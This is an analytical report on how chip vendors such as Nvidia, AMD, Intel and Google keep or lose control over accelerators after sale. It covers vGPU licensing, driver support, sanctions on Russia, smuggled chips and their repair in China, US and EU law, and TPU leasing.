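Nvidia was once stricter. Its *GRID Licensing User Guide*, from when it sold vGPU as a licensed feature of the Tesla M6 and M60 cards, describes no grace period. An unlicensed vGPU was limited from the start to 3 frames a second and a resolution of 1280 by 1024 pixels. The current grace period gives administrators time to fix an ordinary fault before anyone notices.

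A machine using a computing vGPU keeps full capability for seven days by default if it loses contact with the server after getting a licence. A customer that runs its own server can change this period. If Nvidia's server went offline, a machine first started after that would have 20 minutes of full capability.

Ordinary faults, as well as non-payment, can trigger the limit. A firewall may block the connection, the virtual machine's clock may be out of sync with the server's, or all the licences in the pool may be in use. Customers can guard against some of this by running up to nine licence servers as a group, so that another takes over when one fails. They can also set up e-mail warnings about expiring licences, but Nvidia's system sends none by default.

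The licence limit affects whoever is using the virtual machine. If the machine is rented, that user may be a tenant who has paid their bills and has never heard of the licence server.

Nvidia doesn't use software to enforce every vGPU licence. For example, an office that gives a virtual machine an entire GPU to run ordinary desktop programs needs a licence, but only the contract obliges it to buy one. The machine never contacts a licence server, yet Nvidia's status tool shows it as licensed. In some shared desktop systems, every simultaneous user needs a licence, but the software checks for only one. Nvidia evidently trusts business customers to pay where checking would be awkward.

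### Running the server without Nvidia

Customers can choose where the licence server runs. Nvidia hosts the simpler version, the Cloud License Service, on its own website and manages it completely, and customers can't restart it. Customers run the other version, the Delegated License Service, in their own data centres. Nvidia's user guide describes this version as "fully disconnected" from its licensing website. An administrator downloads a file of licences from the website and loads it onto the server by hand. After that, the virtual machines need to reach only that server.

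Machines with no network connection have a third option. Since release 15 of the vGPU software, an administrator has been able to install a licence file directly on a single machine.

An operator can therefore use vGPU at a site that never contacts Nvidia, but only for a limited time. Since version 3.4 of the licensing system, the file for a customer's own server expires three years after the customer downloads it, and the customer then needs a new one from Nvidia. A customer that Nvidia had cut off could keep its machines licensed for up to three years if it had just downloaded a file, or for a few weeks if the file was close to expiring.

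Nvidia introduced the three-year term through an update that customers had other reasons to install. Version 18 of the vGPU driver can get a licence only from a licence server running version 3.4 or later, so a customer that wants the new driver has to upgrade an older server and then download a fresh licence file, which has the three-year term. A customer can avoid the change by keeping an old driver and an old server, but will miss new features, support for newer GPUs and eventually security fixes. Nvidia had already replaced its previous licence server, which reached the end of its life in July 2023.

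The three-year file also affects customers with perpetual licences. Nvidia has sold vGPU both by annual subscription and as a perpetual licence with a separate support contract. In its *vgpu support* material, it promises buyers of the perpetual version that they may use the software "indefinitely, with no expiration". They keep that legal right, but because a server file downloaded under the new rules expires, those who run their own server on current software still depend on Nvidia to issue a new file every three years.

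Blocking the network keeps out a vendor's commands, but it doesn't stop a lease from expiring. A virtual machine that uses Nvidia's cloud server slows down if it loses its connection, because its licence can't be renewed. To impose the limit itself, Nvidia only has to stop renewing licences, as happened in Russia after it left the country. Proposals for offline licensing would apply the same principle to the chip itself.

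### AI work that needs no licence

Most large-scale AI work doesn't use this system. Companies that train big models want whole GPUs, usually many at once, so they have no reason to divide them. On bare metal, Nvidia's ordinary driver runs CUDA programs without a licence server. Recent data-centre GPUs also have a feature called Multi-Instance GPU, which divides them into separate sections in hardware, and programs on bare metal can use those sections without vGPU.

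An operator can hand an entire physical GPU to one virtual machine, which is called passthrough. An older edition of Nvidia's client licensing guide required a licence for computing this way, and software enforced the requirement. The current rules are looser, and AI customers need the licence server only if they use the vGPU driver for computing, according to *NVIDIA Enterprise Licensing Guide*, Newsom's summary of Nvidia's terms. But a vGPU that takes up a whole card still needs a licence, even though the tenant would notice little difference from passthrough.

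Nvidia includes the licence for computing vGPUs in Nvidia AI Enterprise, along with AI tools and support. It sells this package per GPU, as a subscription or a perpetual licence. Newsom notes that Nvidia includes the package with DGX servers that use Hopper chips but sells it separately for those that use the newer Blackwell chips. Rafay, which sells software for managing GPU clusters, reports that some Hopper cards for ordinary servers, including the H200 NVL, come with a five-year subscription tied to the card's serial number. Buyers of these cards may not think about the licence until the subscription ends.

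The suite doesn't cover graphics, so virtual workstations and desktops need separate licences. A company planning to buy H200 NVL cards learned this when it asked on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Does NVIDIA AI Enterprise include vWS, vPC, or vApps licenses*.

Without a subscription, a bare-metal operator loses access to Nvidia's packaged AI software and guaranteed support, but its GPUs still run at full speed with the free driver and open source tools. The same lapse could halt a cloud provider that rents out vGPUs. Nvidia's ability to slow an AI workload by withholding a licence therefore depends on whether the operator uses vGPUs, and operators can change that. Moving tenants from vGPUs to whole GPUs wastes capacity if their jobs are small, but it removes the licence server.

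### Why miners broke one limit and companies pay for the other

Miners profited immediately from getting around the mining limiter, and few software restrictions have given so many people so much to gain from the same workaround. A miner with 1,000 RTX 3060s could gain as much mining power by removing the limit as by buying another 800 to 1,000 limited cards, at a time when cards were scarce and expensive. A developer who found a workaround could offer it to miners worldwide and take a small share of their earnings.

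Hobbyists have also found ways around vGPU licensing, but an organisation such as a hospital or a bank has little reason to use them. It would save only a fee, while risking a copyright claim, losing Nvidia's support and relying on software that might stop working after the next update. If the fee is too high, it can use bare metal instead, which is legal and requires no vGPU licence fee.

Miners and vGPU customers also had very different relationships with Nvidia. Miners bought cards from shops, resellers and each other, often without Nvidia learning their names. They ran one program, needed no support and could stay on an old driver for as long as mining with it made money. vGPU customers have accounts with Nvidia, take regular security updates and may want to be among the first to get the next generation of chips, so they have a lot to lose if Nvidia catches them cheating.

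A customer who buys a vGPU subscription expects it to end, and each renewal gives Nvidia another chance to refuse, change the terms or fix a weakness in the system. By contrast, Nvidia sold each LHR card once, with a fixed limit. It could strengthen that limit later only if the owner installed a new driver, which miners had good reason not to do.

The limiter's task was also technically harder. Nvidia had to write software that could tell Ethereum mining from everything else a GPU does, and miners could keep changing their programs to avoid detection. The vGPU driver checks only whether the machine has a valid licence, so users gain nothing by disguising their work. A vendor that wanted to block one kind of AI work and allow the rest would face the same detection problem, probably in a worse form, because AI programs vary far more than programs for mining one cryptocurrency.

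Nvidia imposed neither limit on cards it had already sold without one. Owners of the original RTX 3080 could go on mining at full speed, and according to Nvidia's *GRID Licensing Guide* (2016), its older GRID K1 and K2 cards needed no vGPU licence when newer cards did. So owners' anger at losing something they had paid for can't explain why only the limiter failed. Exempting older cards did weaken the limiter, because miners could still buy them second-hand. It had no similar effect on vGPU licensing, because customers who wanted better performance had to move to newer cards anyway.

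The success of the vGPU licence is also weaker evidence for vendor control than it appears, because the customers who use it mostly want to obey it. Those with the strongest reasons to defeat it, such as a laboratory training a large model on restricted chips, can avoid it by running on bare metal. If every GPU needed such a licence to compute at all, Nvidia would face opponents with at least as much to gain as the miners had, some with a government's resources. Intel has charged to activate features already built into some of its server processors, but there too the basic processor works without payment.

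## Withdrawal of support: Russia and smuggled chips in China

Chip vendors normally repair or replace faulty cards under warranty, and afterwards they or their partners can sell repairs and spare parts. They also provide new drivers, security fixes and new versions of libraries such as CUDA. A vendor can withhold this support, and since 2022 two groups of owners have lost some or all of it: Russian companies that bought chips legally before the invasion of Ukraine, and Chinese organisations holding chips that the United States had barred from export to China.

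Even customers in good standing get fixes for a given driver only for a limited time. Nvidia's *Driver Lifecycle* divides the company's data-centre drivers into branches. New feature branches appear about every quarter and are for early adopters. Production branches appear about twice a year and get quarterly fixes for one year. At least once per chip architecture, Nvidia picks a production branch for long-term support, which means three years of bug fixes and critical security fixes "on a reasonable effort basis".

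Support periods for the long-term branches overlap. According to endoflife.date, a community-run tracker, support for branch 535 ended in June 2026, branch 580 will get security fixes until August 2028, and branch 620, released in November 2026, will get them until November 2029. A customer that wants continuous fixes has to switch branches at least every three years.

### What Volta owners lose, and when

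Nvidia is retiring its Maxwell, Pascal and Volta chip architectures. Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains the process to programmers. Volta, the newest of the three, is the architecture of the Tesla V100, the $9,000 card that GeForce buyers were avoiding in 2017.

The first loss came in August 2025, when Nvidia dropped Volta from the compiler in CUDA 13.0. A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions for a particular chip. The compiler in CUDA 12.9 still supports Volta, and programs built with it run as before. V100 owners can therefore keep writing software, but without the features Nvidia adds from version 13.0 onwards.

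Driver support lasts longer. Driver branch 580 is the last that works with Volta, and Nvidia has promised to maintain it until mid-2028, about 11 years after the V100 came out. After that the driver will still run, but Nvidia will no longer fix its flaws. An owner also can't run a V100 in the same machine as a future GPU that needs a later driver.

Other developers' decisions can affect owners before driver support ends. Nvidia dropped Volta from newer versions of cuDNN, its library of routines for neural networks. PyTorch, the open source framework in which many developers write AI programs, uses cuDNN. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that the project could not update cuDNN while it kept Volta, so it removed Volta from its ready-made files for CUDA 12.8. The files for CUDA 12.6 still include Volta, so V100 owners can use those to run PyTorch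 2.11.

Losing support does not make a V100 slower at work it already does. Support for an older architecture, Kepler, has already ended. Its last driver branch, 470, received its final fixes in mid-2024, but a Kepler card with that driver can still run the programs written for it.

A company that owned H100s, the data-centre GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022, would be stuck with its current driver if Nvidia cut it off today. Outside developers would keep writing software for the H100 because many other people use it, but the company would have trouble once that software required a newer driver.

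### What the vendors stopped in Russia

The three big American vendors stopped selling in Russia within weeks of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. AMD (2022) announced that it had suspended sales and distribution to Russia, Belarus and the occupied Donetsk and Luhansk regions, and had reminded its distributors and partners of their contractual obligations. Intel suspended all shipments to customers in Russia and Belarus. In a second statement, it suspended all business operations in Russia, where it had 1,200 employees. Evertiq's *Nvidia ends all activities in Russia* dates Intel's second suspension to April.

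Nvidia stopped selling products in Russia in March 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's GeForce Now to Shutter in Russia Amid Quality Concerns*, but kept its office there open until October. Lee (2022), in *Nvidia says it is ceasing all activities in Russia, relocating employees*, quoted the company as saying that it could "no longer operate effectively there". Employees could keep their jobs by moving abroad.

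| Company | What stopped | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Sales and distribution | March 2022 | Company statement |
| Intel | Shipments | March 2022 | Company statement |
| Intel | All business operations | April 2022 | Company statement, dated by the trade press |
| Intel | Driver downloads | 2022, restored later that year | Unnamed sources |
| Nvidia | Sales | March 2022 | Press report; Nvidia later confirmed that it had suspended shipments |
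| Nvidia | Sale and renewal of vGPU licences | After the invasion | Russian press report |
| Nvidia | Office and all other activities | October 2022 | Company statement |
| GFN.ru, which ran Nvidia's game-streaming service in Russia | Streaming | October 2023 | Service's own announcement |

The evidence on driver downloads is weaker than the evidence on sales, and it suggests that the vendors did not hold drivers back for long. In *Russia*, an article for Tom's Hardware, Alcorn (2023) reported from unnamed sources that Intel had at first blocked downloads and then restored them late in 2022. Intel did not confirm a block. It said that nothing had changed recently, that it complied with all sanctions, and that access to driver updates was part of its "warranty obligations". Intel had stopped doing business in Russia but evidently still felt bound to people who had bought its products.

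On 23 October 2024, users in Russia and Belarus couldn't download GeForce drivers from Nvidia's website or through its app. *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates for users from Russia* (Volokita, 2024) presented this as a deliberate block but noted that downloads worked through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. The downloads worked again by the next day, and *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (www1.ru, 2024) attributed the failure to a presumed technical error. The episode is better evidence that Russians could normally get drivers two years after Nvidia left Russia than that Nvidia tried to stop them.

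### Chips that were already in Russia

Nvidia's refusal to renew vGPU licences reduced the capacity of hardware that Russians already owned. Andreikovets, in *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*, relayed a report by the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that a server with two Nvidia cards could once serve eight players at a time but could now serve only two. The operators had probably fallen back on passthrough, which gives each player a whole card. Their capacity fell by three quarters, and their prices began to rise.

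The same report predicted trouble at the supercomputers of Yandex, Sberbank and the telecoms company MTS. That prediction is doubtful for training AI models on whole GPUs, which does not require a vGPU licence.

Yandex's largest machine, Chervonenkis, has 1,592 A100s, the data-centre GPU that came before the H100, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*. It ranked 19th in the world in November 2021. TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers by speed, still listed it in 101st place in June 2026, with the same measured speed. Yandex had probably not submitted a new test, so the listing doesn't prove that the machine was still running in 2026, or that all its GPUs were. However, there is no public sign that Nvidia's departure stopped it.

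In 2026, the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media relayed an investigation which found that Moscow State University had built a new supercomputer, MSU-270, with Nvidia parts bought through a Chinese intermediary after Nvidia had left Russia. The machine was worth at least $37.4 million, so the university was willing to spend heavily on Nvidia hardware with no prospect of official support. Its older supercomputer, Lomonosov-2, breaks down frequently. Missing spare parts could be one reason, but the machine's age could explain the breakdowns just as well.

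### How many smuggled chips are in China

The United States barred exports of the A100 and H100 to China in September 2022 and tightened its rules in October 2023. Smuggling grew afterwards. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He did not give senators a number, and McGuire (2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*) considered this failure the main disappointment of the hearing.

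Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most thorough public estimate, puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. The central estimate is about 466,000 physical chips.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the figure in two ways. The first starts with smuggling cases from indictments and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest, a US indictment accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected cases. Its central guess is that about a quarter of smuggled computing power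 is detected, though it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method starts from the Chinese grey market. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a middleman. This gives about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two methods, with more weight on the documented cases.

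| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The other two estimates come from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank whose published figure for 2024 was about 140,000 physical chips, and from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. Both agree with Epoch AI's estimate within the margins of error, but the three are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its grey-market method from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller sells, all three estimates share the error.

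Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, directly documented only 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, and 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes. C4ADS is almost certain that these counts understate the true volume.

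Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power would be a little under a quarter of that total. Either way, a vendor's refusal to support smuggled chips affects a large part of Chinese AI.

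### Nvidia's refusal and the repair shops

In July 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that only Nvidia and its authorised partners could provide the support customers need, and that using restricted products without it was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The statement appears in the Reuters report *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), but the rest of the report seems inconsistent with it.

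About a dozen small companies in China were then repairing advanced Nvidia chips, according to two of them in Shenzhen. They worked mainly on H100s, which Nvidia had never been allowed to sell in China. The owners of one of the two had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years. They took on AI chips in late 2024 and soon had enough work to set up a separate company, which repaired up to 500 a month. Its test room could hold 256 servers and was used to reproduce the conditions in a customer's data centre. The other had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them, and could handle up to 200 a month.

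Both offered similar services: testing software, repairing fans, finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. The first charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. The second charged about 10% of the chip's original price. That would be about $2,500 for an H100, based on the value of around $25,000 each in one smuggling case on Epoch AI's list, so the two charged roughly the same.

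Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a GPU that fails within its three-year warranty. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. A Chinese company with 1,000 ageing H100s might therefore need 200 to 500 repairs a year. At the first firm's prices, those repairs would cost between $280,000 and $1.4 million, or about 1% to 6% of the chips' original value. A company that has already paid smugglers' prices can probably afford that.

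Repair capacity may be a bigger problem than price. If all 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate needed repair every two to five years, China would need roughly 90,000 to 230,000 repairs a year. A dozen firms working at the pace of the larger Shenzhen company could do 72,000 a year. Most of the smuggled chips were still fairly new at the end of 2025, so the heaviest demand is still to come and the repair trade has time to grow. Gaming-GPU workshops can evidently start repairing AI chips quickly, but it is less clear that they can fix the newest Blackwell chips, which made up around half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

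Software is easier to get than parts. Nvidia puts its ordinary drivers on public download pages. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for legal sale in China, has the same architecture as the H100. Nvidia could hardly stop people from getting drivers for smuggled H100s without also cutting off lawful customers or checking each chip's identity.

Little direct evidence from 2026 shows whether missing support has held Chinese AI developers back. The 2026 research by Epoch AI and C4ADS is about how many chips people smuggled and bought, and it reveals little about how well the chips ran. Buyers seem undeterred. C4ADS found purchases from July 2025 to January 2026, well after Nvidia's warning, at about $30,000 per chip. This continued buying counts against the word "nonstarter", but it doesn't prove that the lack of support is harmless, because a buyer with no good alternative would accept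 poor support.

### A legal duty to refuse

Nvidia could not legally help these owners even if it wanted to. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, lists ten general prohibitions in *Part 736* of its regulations. The tenth forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, use, transport "or otherwise service" an item under American export control, in whole or in part, knowing that a violation, such as an illegal export, has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. BIS can grant a license for a particular case, but none of the standing exceptions in its rules applies.

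The word "service" plainly covers repairing a smuggled H100 or shipping a replacement. It probably also covers writing a software fix for a customer whose servers Nvidia knows to be smuggled. Posting a driver on a public website is different because Nvidia has no particular illegal item in mind, but the regulation doesn't address this case.

Whether support breaks the rule depends on what the people giving it know. American export rules define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and let officials infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts, so Nvidia can't protect itself by never asking. One broker on Epoch AI's list arranged a $120 million order, large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Such help breaks the rule only if those who give it know, or should have realised, where the chips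 are going.

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies anywhere in the world that merely using certain Huawei AI chips could violate the prohibition, because Huawei had probably designed or made them in violation of American controls. The guidance also covers boards and servers, and the penalties it lists include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. By the same logic, the Shenzhen workshops and their customers break American law each time they repair or run a smuggled H100. Neither activity is illegal in China, so the rule has little force there. It constrains Nvidia far more, because Nvidia has American offices, executives and export licences to lose.

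This prohibition does not cover Yandex's Chervonenkis if its A100s reached Russia legally, as their date suggests. Separate sanctions restrict sending new parts to Russia, but Intel evidently thought it could offer driver downloads there without violating those sanctions. Nvidia would, however, risk prosecution if it knowingly serviced the parts in MSU-270. The support that a vendor can legally give two Russian owners of similar chips can therefore differ, depending on when and how the chips entered Russia.

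### A European duty to provide updates

European law, by contrast, will soon push vendors to keep supporting their products. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. Manufacturers must deal with security flaws in these products throughout a support period that reflects how long people can be expected to use them. The period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes European Commission guidance that five years is "a floor, not a default". Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later.

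The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act don't apply until 11 December 2027, the date of full application given in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Under the European Union's *Article 69 Transitional provisions* (2024), products that reach the market before that date are exempt from the requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later. Owners of almost every accelerator now running in Europe will therefore have no right to updates under the Act.

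Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and cover older products too. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must alert the authorities within 24 hours and tell affected users. Nvidia must therefore warn European owners of today's chips about such a flaw, but the Act doesn't require the company to fix it.

Even for later products, the Act may require little of Nvidia beyond what it already does. Volta will have had about 11 years of security fixes by 2028. Three-year driver branches may also comply, because a manufacturer can limit its fixes to the latest version of its software if users can upgrade for free and without paying to change their systems. The Act matters more as a limit on what vendors could do in a dispute, because from 2028 an American vendor that withheld security fixes to put pressure on European customers would be breaking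 EU law.

The Act and the American prohibition will seldom conflict. The European duties apply to products that a company supplies on the EU market, so they do not cover a server smuggled from Malaysia to Shenzhen. A conflict could arise over a chip sold in Germany and then smuggled to China, but Nvidia could probably satisfy both laws by publishing a fix for everyone and refusing to help the smuggler's customer individually. That customer could still download the fix, so the Act may slightly help owners whom the US government wants to cut off.

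### Months or years

The damage from a complete refusal of support would depend on what the owner uses the chips for. One argument is that a cluster without support starts to deteriorate within months. Nvidia issues security fixes every quarter, so an owner who can't get them will soon be running a driver with publicly known flaws. New AI programs may need newer libraries than the owner has. Software for a recently launched chip also tends to improve quickly in its first year or two, and an owner cut off early would miss those improvements.

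The opposing argument is that operators of large clusters often avoid updates anyway. Nvidia offers long-term branches because many customers want a driver that changes as little as possible. A laboratory on an isolated network also has little to fear from outsiders, and it can keep improving its own programs with the compiler it already has.

For software, the second argument is stronger when the owner is a single organisation doing its own work. Such an owner falls behind its competitors but keeps the performance it had on the day of the cut-off, and Volta's history suggests that serious incompatibility takes years to develop. The first argument is stronger for a cloud provider, whose tenants bring their own programs and expect current libraries. Some tenants may also be hostile, so an unpatched flaw in a driver could expose one customer's data to another. The provider might start losing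 business within a few months. In practice, both kinds of owner can usually find a way to download drivers, which further weakens the threat of withdrawing support.

Losing hardware support is harder to cope with than losing software support. Chips fail whatever software they run, and a large training run uses many GPUs in step, so one failure can halt the whole job until someone swaps in a spare. If an owner could get no repairs and its GPUs lasted two to five years, it would lose on average a fifth to a half of its original fleet each year once the machines had aged. It could delay this by buying extra chips at the start and stripping broken cards for parts. The workshops in Shenzhen delay it further by repairing chips for a modest fee.

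A vendor that refuses support also loses influence over the buyer. While Nvidia still sold licences and ran an office in Russia, it could threaten to withdraw both. After it withdrew them, Yandex still had the A100s and Nvidia had little influence left over it.

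## How AMD, Intel and Google differ from Nvidia

Much of Nvidia's leverage over chips it has sold comes from closed software that owners continue to need. AMD publishes the source code of most of its equivalent software, so it has less to withhold. Intel sold some server processors with features switched off and charged owners to switch them on. Google has the most control of the four because it mostly rents out its accelerators, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and runs the machines itself.

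### AMD's open source software

ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, is a collection of components, each with its own licence. AMD's *ROCm licenses* lists 65 of them. About 50 carry the MIT licence, which only requires people to keep the copyright notice, and most of the others have similarly permissive licences. The kernel driver is under version 2 of the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code.

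| Part of AMD's software | Licence | Could an owner maintain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | GPL 2.0 | Yes |
| Runtime, which passes work to the GPU | NCSA (permissive) | Yes |
| Compiler | Apache (permissive) | Yes |
| Libraries for mathematics and neural networks | Mostly MIT | Yes |
| RCCL, which moves data between GPUs | Custom, with public source code | Yes |
| ROCprof Trace Decoder, a tool for analysing performance | Closed, binary only | No |
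| Firmware | Closed and signed | No |

AMD built RCCL from NCCL, Nvidia's open source library for the same job, and Nvidia's permissive terms still apply to that code. AMD supplies the trace decoder and some optimisations for its CPU compiler only as binaries, but a company can train a model without either. AMD's *ROCm license* (2026) explains that proprietary packages have their own directory on the download site, so owners can tell which parts are closed.

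None of the open source licences restricts where people may run the code. A hosting company can run it on AMD gaming cards in a data centre and rent the cards out. Nvidia bans the use of its GeForce drivers in data centres, but AMD has no known equivalent. AMD has stricter terms for some closed software. A licence that AMD (2024) wrote for pre-release programs is revocable and non-transferable, and covers only systems with AMD processors. AMD could put similar terms on future versions of its libraries, but owners could keep using and changing the versions it has already published.

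If AMD refused to support an owner, the owner could still keep the driver working with new versions of Linux, fix security flaws in it, and adapt the compiler and libraries to new AI programs. Others already do some of this work. AMD's driver is part of the standard Linux kernel, and kernel developers normally update drivers when they change something those drivers depend on. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, packages AMD's runtime for its users. When AMD stopped selling to Russia in 2022, owners there kept the same rights to the published code as everyone else.

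Those rights are most useful to an owner with good engineers. The MIT licence provides the code "as is", so it doesn't oblige AMD to fix anything, and keeping a mathematics library fast on a complicated chip takes specialists. A large cloud company could hire them, while a university with 50 cards would mostly depend on what others published. The university would still be better off than the owner of an Nvidia card, who has no source code for most of CUDA.

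Firmware is the main exception, because only AMD can sign a repaired version. Like Nvidia, AMD can also refuse to sell spare parts and new chips.

### Intel On Demand

In 2021 Intel unveiled Software Defined Silicon, later renamed Intel On Demand. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, Intel aimed to sell processors and then charge extra to activate circuits already in the silicon. These circuits speed up jobs such as compression, encryption and moving data. Intel calls them accelerators, but they are small parts of an ordinary server processor, not AI chips.

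Intel On Demand covered the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon server processors. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* compares On Demand to the Intel Upgrade Service, an earlier scheme that let owners of a cheap Pentium desktop processor pay to unlock more of its capabilities.

A customer who bought a feature received a signed activation file. An administrator then used Intel's Linux driver to write the activation file and a certificate containing a key into the processor's permanent memory. The processor used the key to check the file and, if the check succeeded, changed its own configuration. The feature became available after a full power-down and restart. The check happened inside the processor, so it needed no connection to Intel.

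Intel designed the system to add features, and it is unclear whether the system could also remove them. TechSpot described it as able to "selectively block or unlock" parts of a processor, but this may only mean that Intel shipped processors with some features off. The Linux driver can install a key, install an activation file and read the processor's status, but it has no separate command to revoke a feature. A later signed file could in principle switch a feature off, but the operator would have to install it and would have little reason to. There is no public record of Intel revoking a feature.

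Intel appears to have abandoned On Demand. It archived the project's public code in November 2025, and its newer Xeon 6 processors don't offer the scheme. TechRadar reported that Intel had removed most of the support pages from its website without a formal announcement. TechRadar says customers refused to pay extra for circuits they had already bought, which is plausible, but Intel has not confirmed it.

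Customers who activated a feature should keep it, because the processor stores the activation. Those who never did may no longer be able to buy it. If so, Intel has permanently locked part of their hardware by ending sales of activations, without sending a command to any machine.

### TPUs that Google rents out

Google began using TPUs for its own services in the mid-2010s and has rented them to cloud customers since 2018. For these customers, Google is both the chip vendor and the operator. It owns the TPUs, runs the machines, writes the software and manages their accounts.

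Like any cloud provider, Google can therefore stop a customer's work by suspending the account. Google Cloud's standard terms allow this when, for example, a customer violates the acceptable use policy. A large customer can negotiate limits on suspension, as OpenAI did with CoreWeave.

A big customer also has some commercial protection. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7* that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, would rent 600,000 TPUs from Google Cloud in a deal they estimated at $42 billion. Google has also invested in Anthropic. Suspending Anthropic without a very good reason would therefore be expensive for Google, even though the two companies sell competing AI models.

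### TPUs in other companies' data centres

Google has recently started putting TPUs in other companies' buildings. In 2025 The Decoder relayed a report that Google was discussing this with Meta and others. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that Google would deliver TPUs to "a select group of customers in their own data centers" (quoted in Futuriom's *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service*, 2026). Deliveries began that spring, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*, but Google expects the vast majority of the revenue from its existing sales agreements in 2027. So Google has little track record yet of dealing with these customers after delivery.

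Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented. Besides the 600,000 rented TPUs, Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic would buy 400,000 from Broadcom in finished racks worth about $10 billion. Broadcom is the American chip company that turns Google's TPU designs into manufacturable chips. Fluidstack, a neocloud, would install and test the racks and do the hands-on work afterwards.

Later documents show that Anthropic leases many of its racks. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a finance company called AI XPV Platform is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract under which an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom itself. The two accounts may concern different batches of racks.

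| | TPUs rented from Google Cloud | Racks leased from AI XPV Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips? | Google | AI XPV Platform |
| Who runs the site? | Google | Fluidstack, mostly in buildings it rents from developers |
| Who writes the TPU's compiler and runtime? | Google | Google |
| What can happen if Anthropic stops paying? | Google can suspend the account | Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks |

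The lease gives Broadcom a right over the racks that an ordinary chip vendor loses when it sells its chips. Broadcom can use this right only after a default, and doing so would move the chips to someone else without disabling them.

Google has a less obvious right over some of the buildings. It promised lenders that it would cover part of their losses if Fluidstack stopped paying rent. At Lake Mariner, which the developer TeraWulf is building, Google can pay the missed rent and take over Fluidstack's lease, but only if Fluidstack defaults. Google would then control the building that houses Anthropic's TPUs, though Anthropic's own contract would presumably limit what Google could do there.

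Google's strongest influence over TPUs outside its own data centres is through software. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said in October 2026 that a TPU system combines hardware with "system software, compilers" and optical networking (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). According to Tom's Hardware, Google owns the TPU software, though Broadcom helps produce the chips.

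Much of this software is closed. In late 2025 Patel and colleagues criticised Google for not publishing the source code of the TPU compiler, the runtime or MegaScale, its program for training across several large groups of TPUs. They said that users struggled to work out why their programs failed. Google has published other code, including TPU routines for vLLM, a popular open source program for running language models, but this code doesn't replace the compiler.

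Large TPU clusters also need software for their network. A rack of the Ironwood generation holds 64 TPUs. Software joins racks into groups of up to 9,216 chips by adjusting optical switches that direct light between racks. It can also route around a faulty rack. An owner that wanted to maintain a large cluster without Google would have to understand this network as well as the chips.

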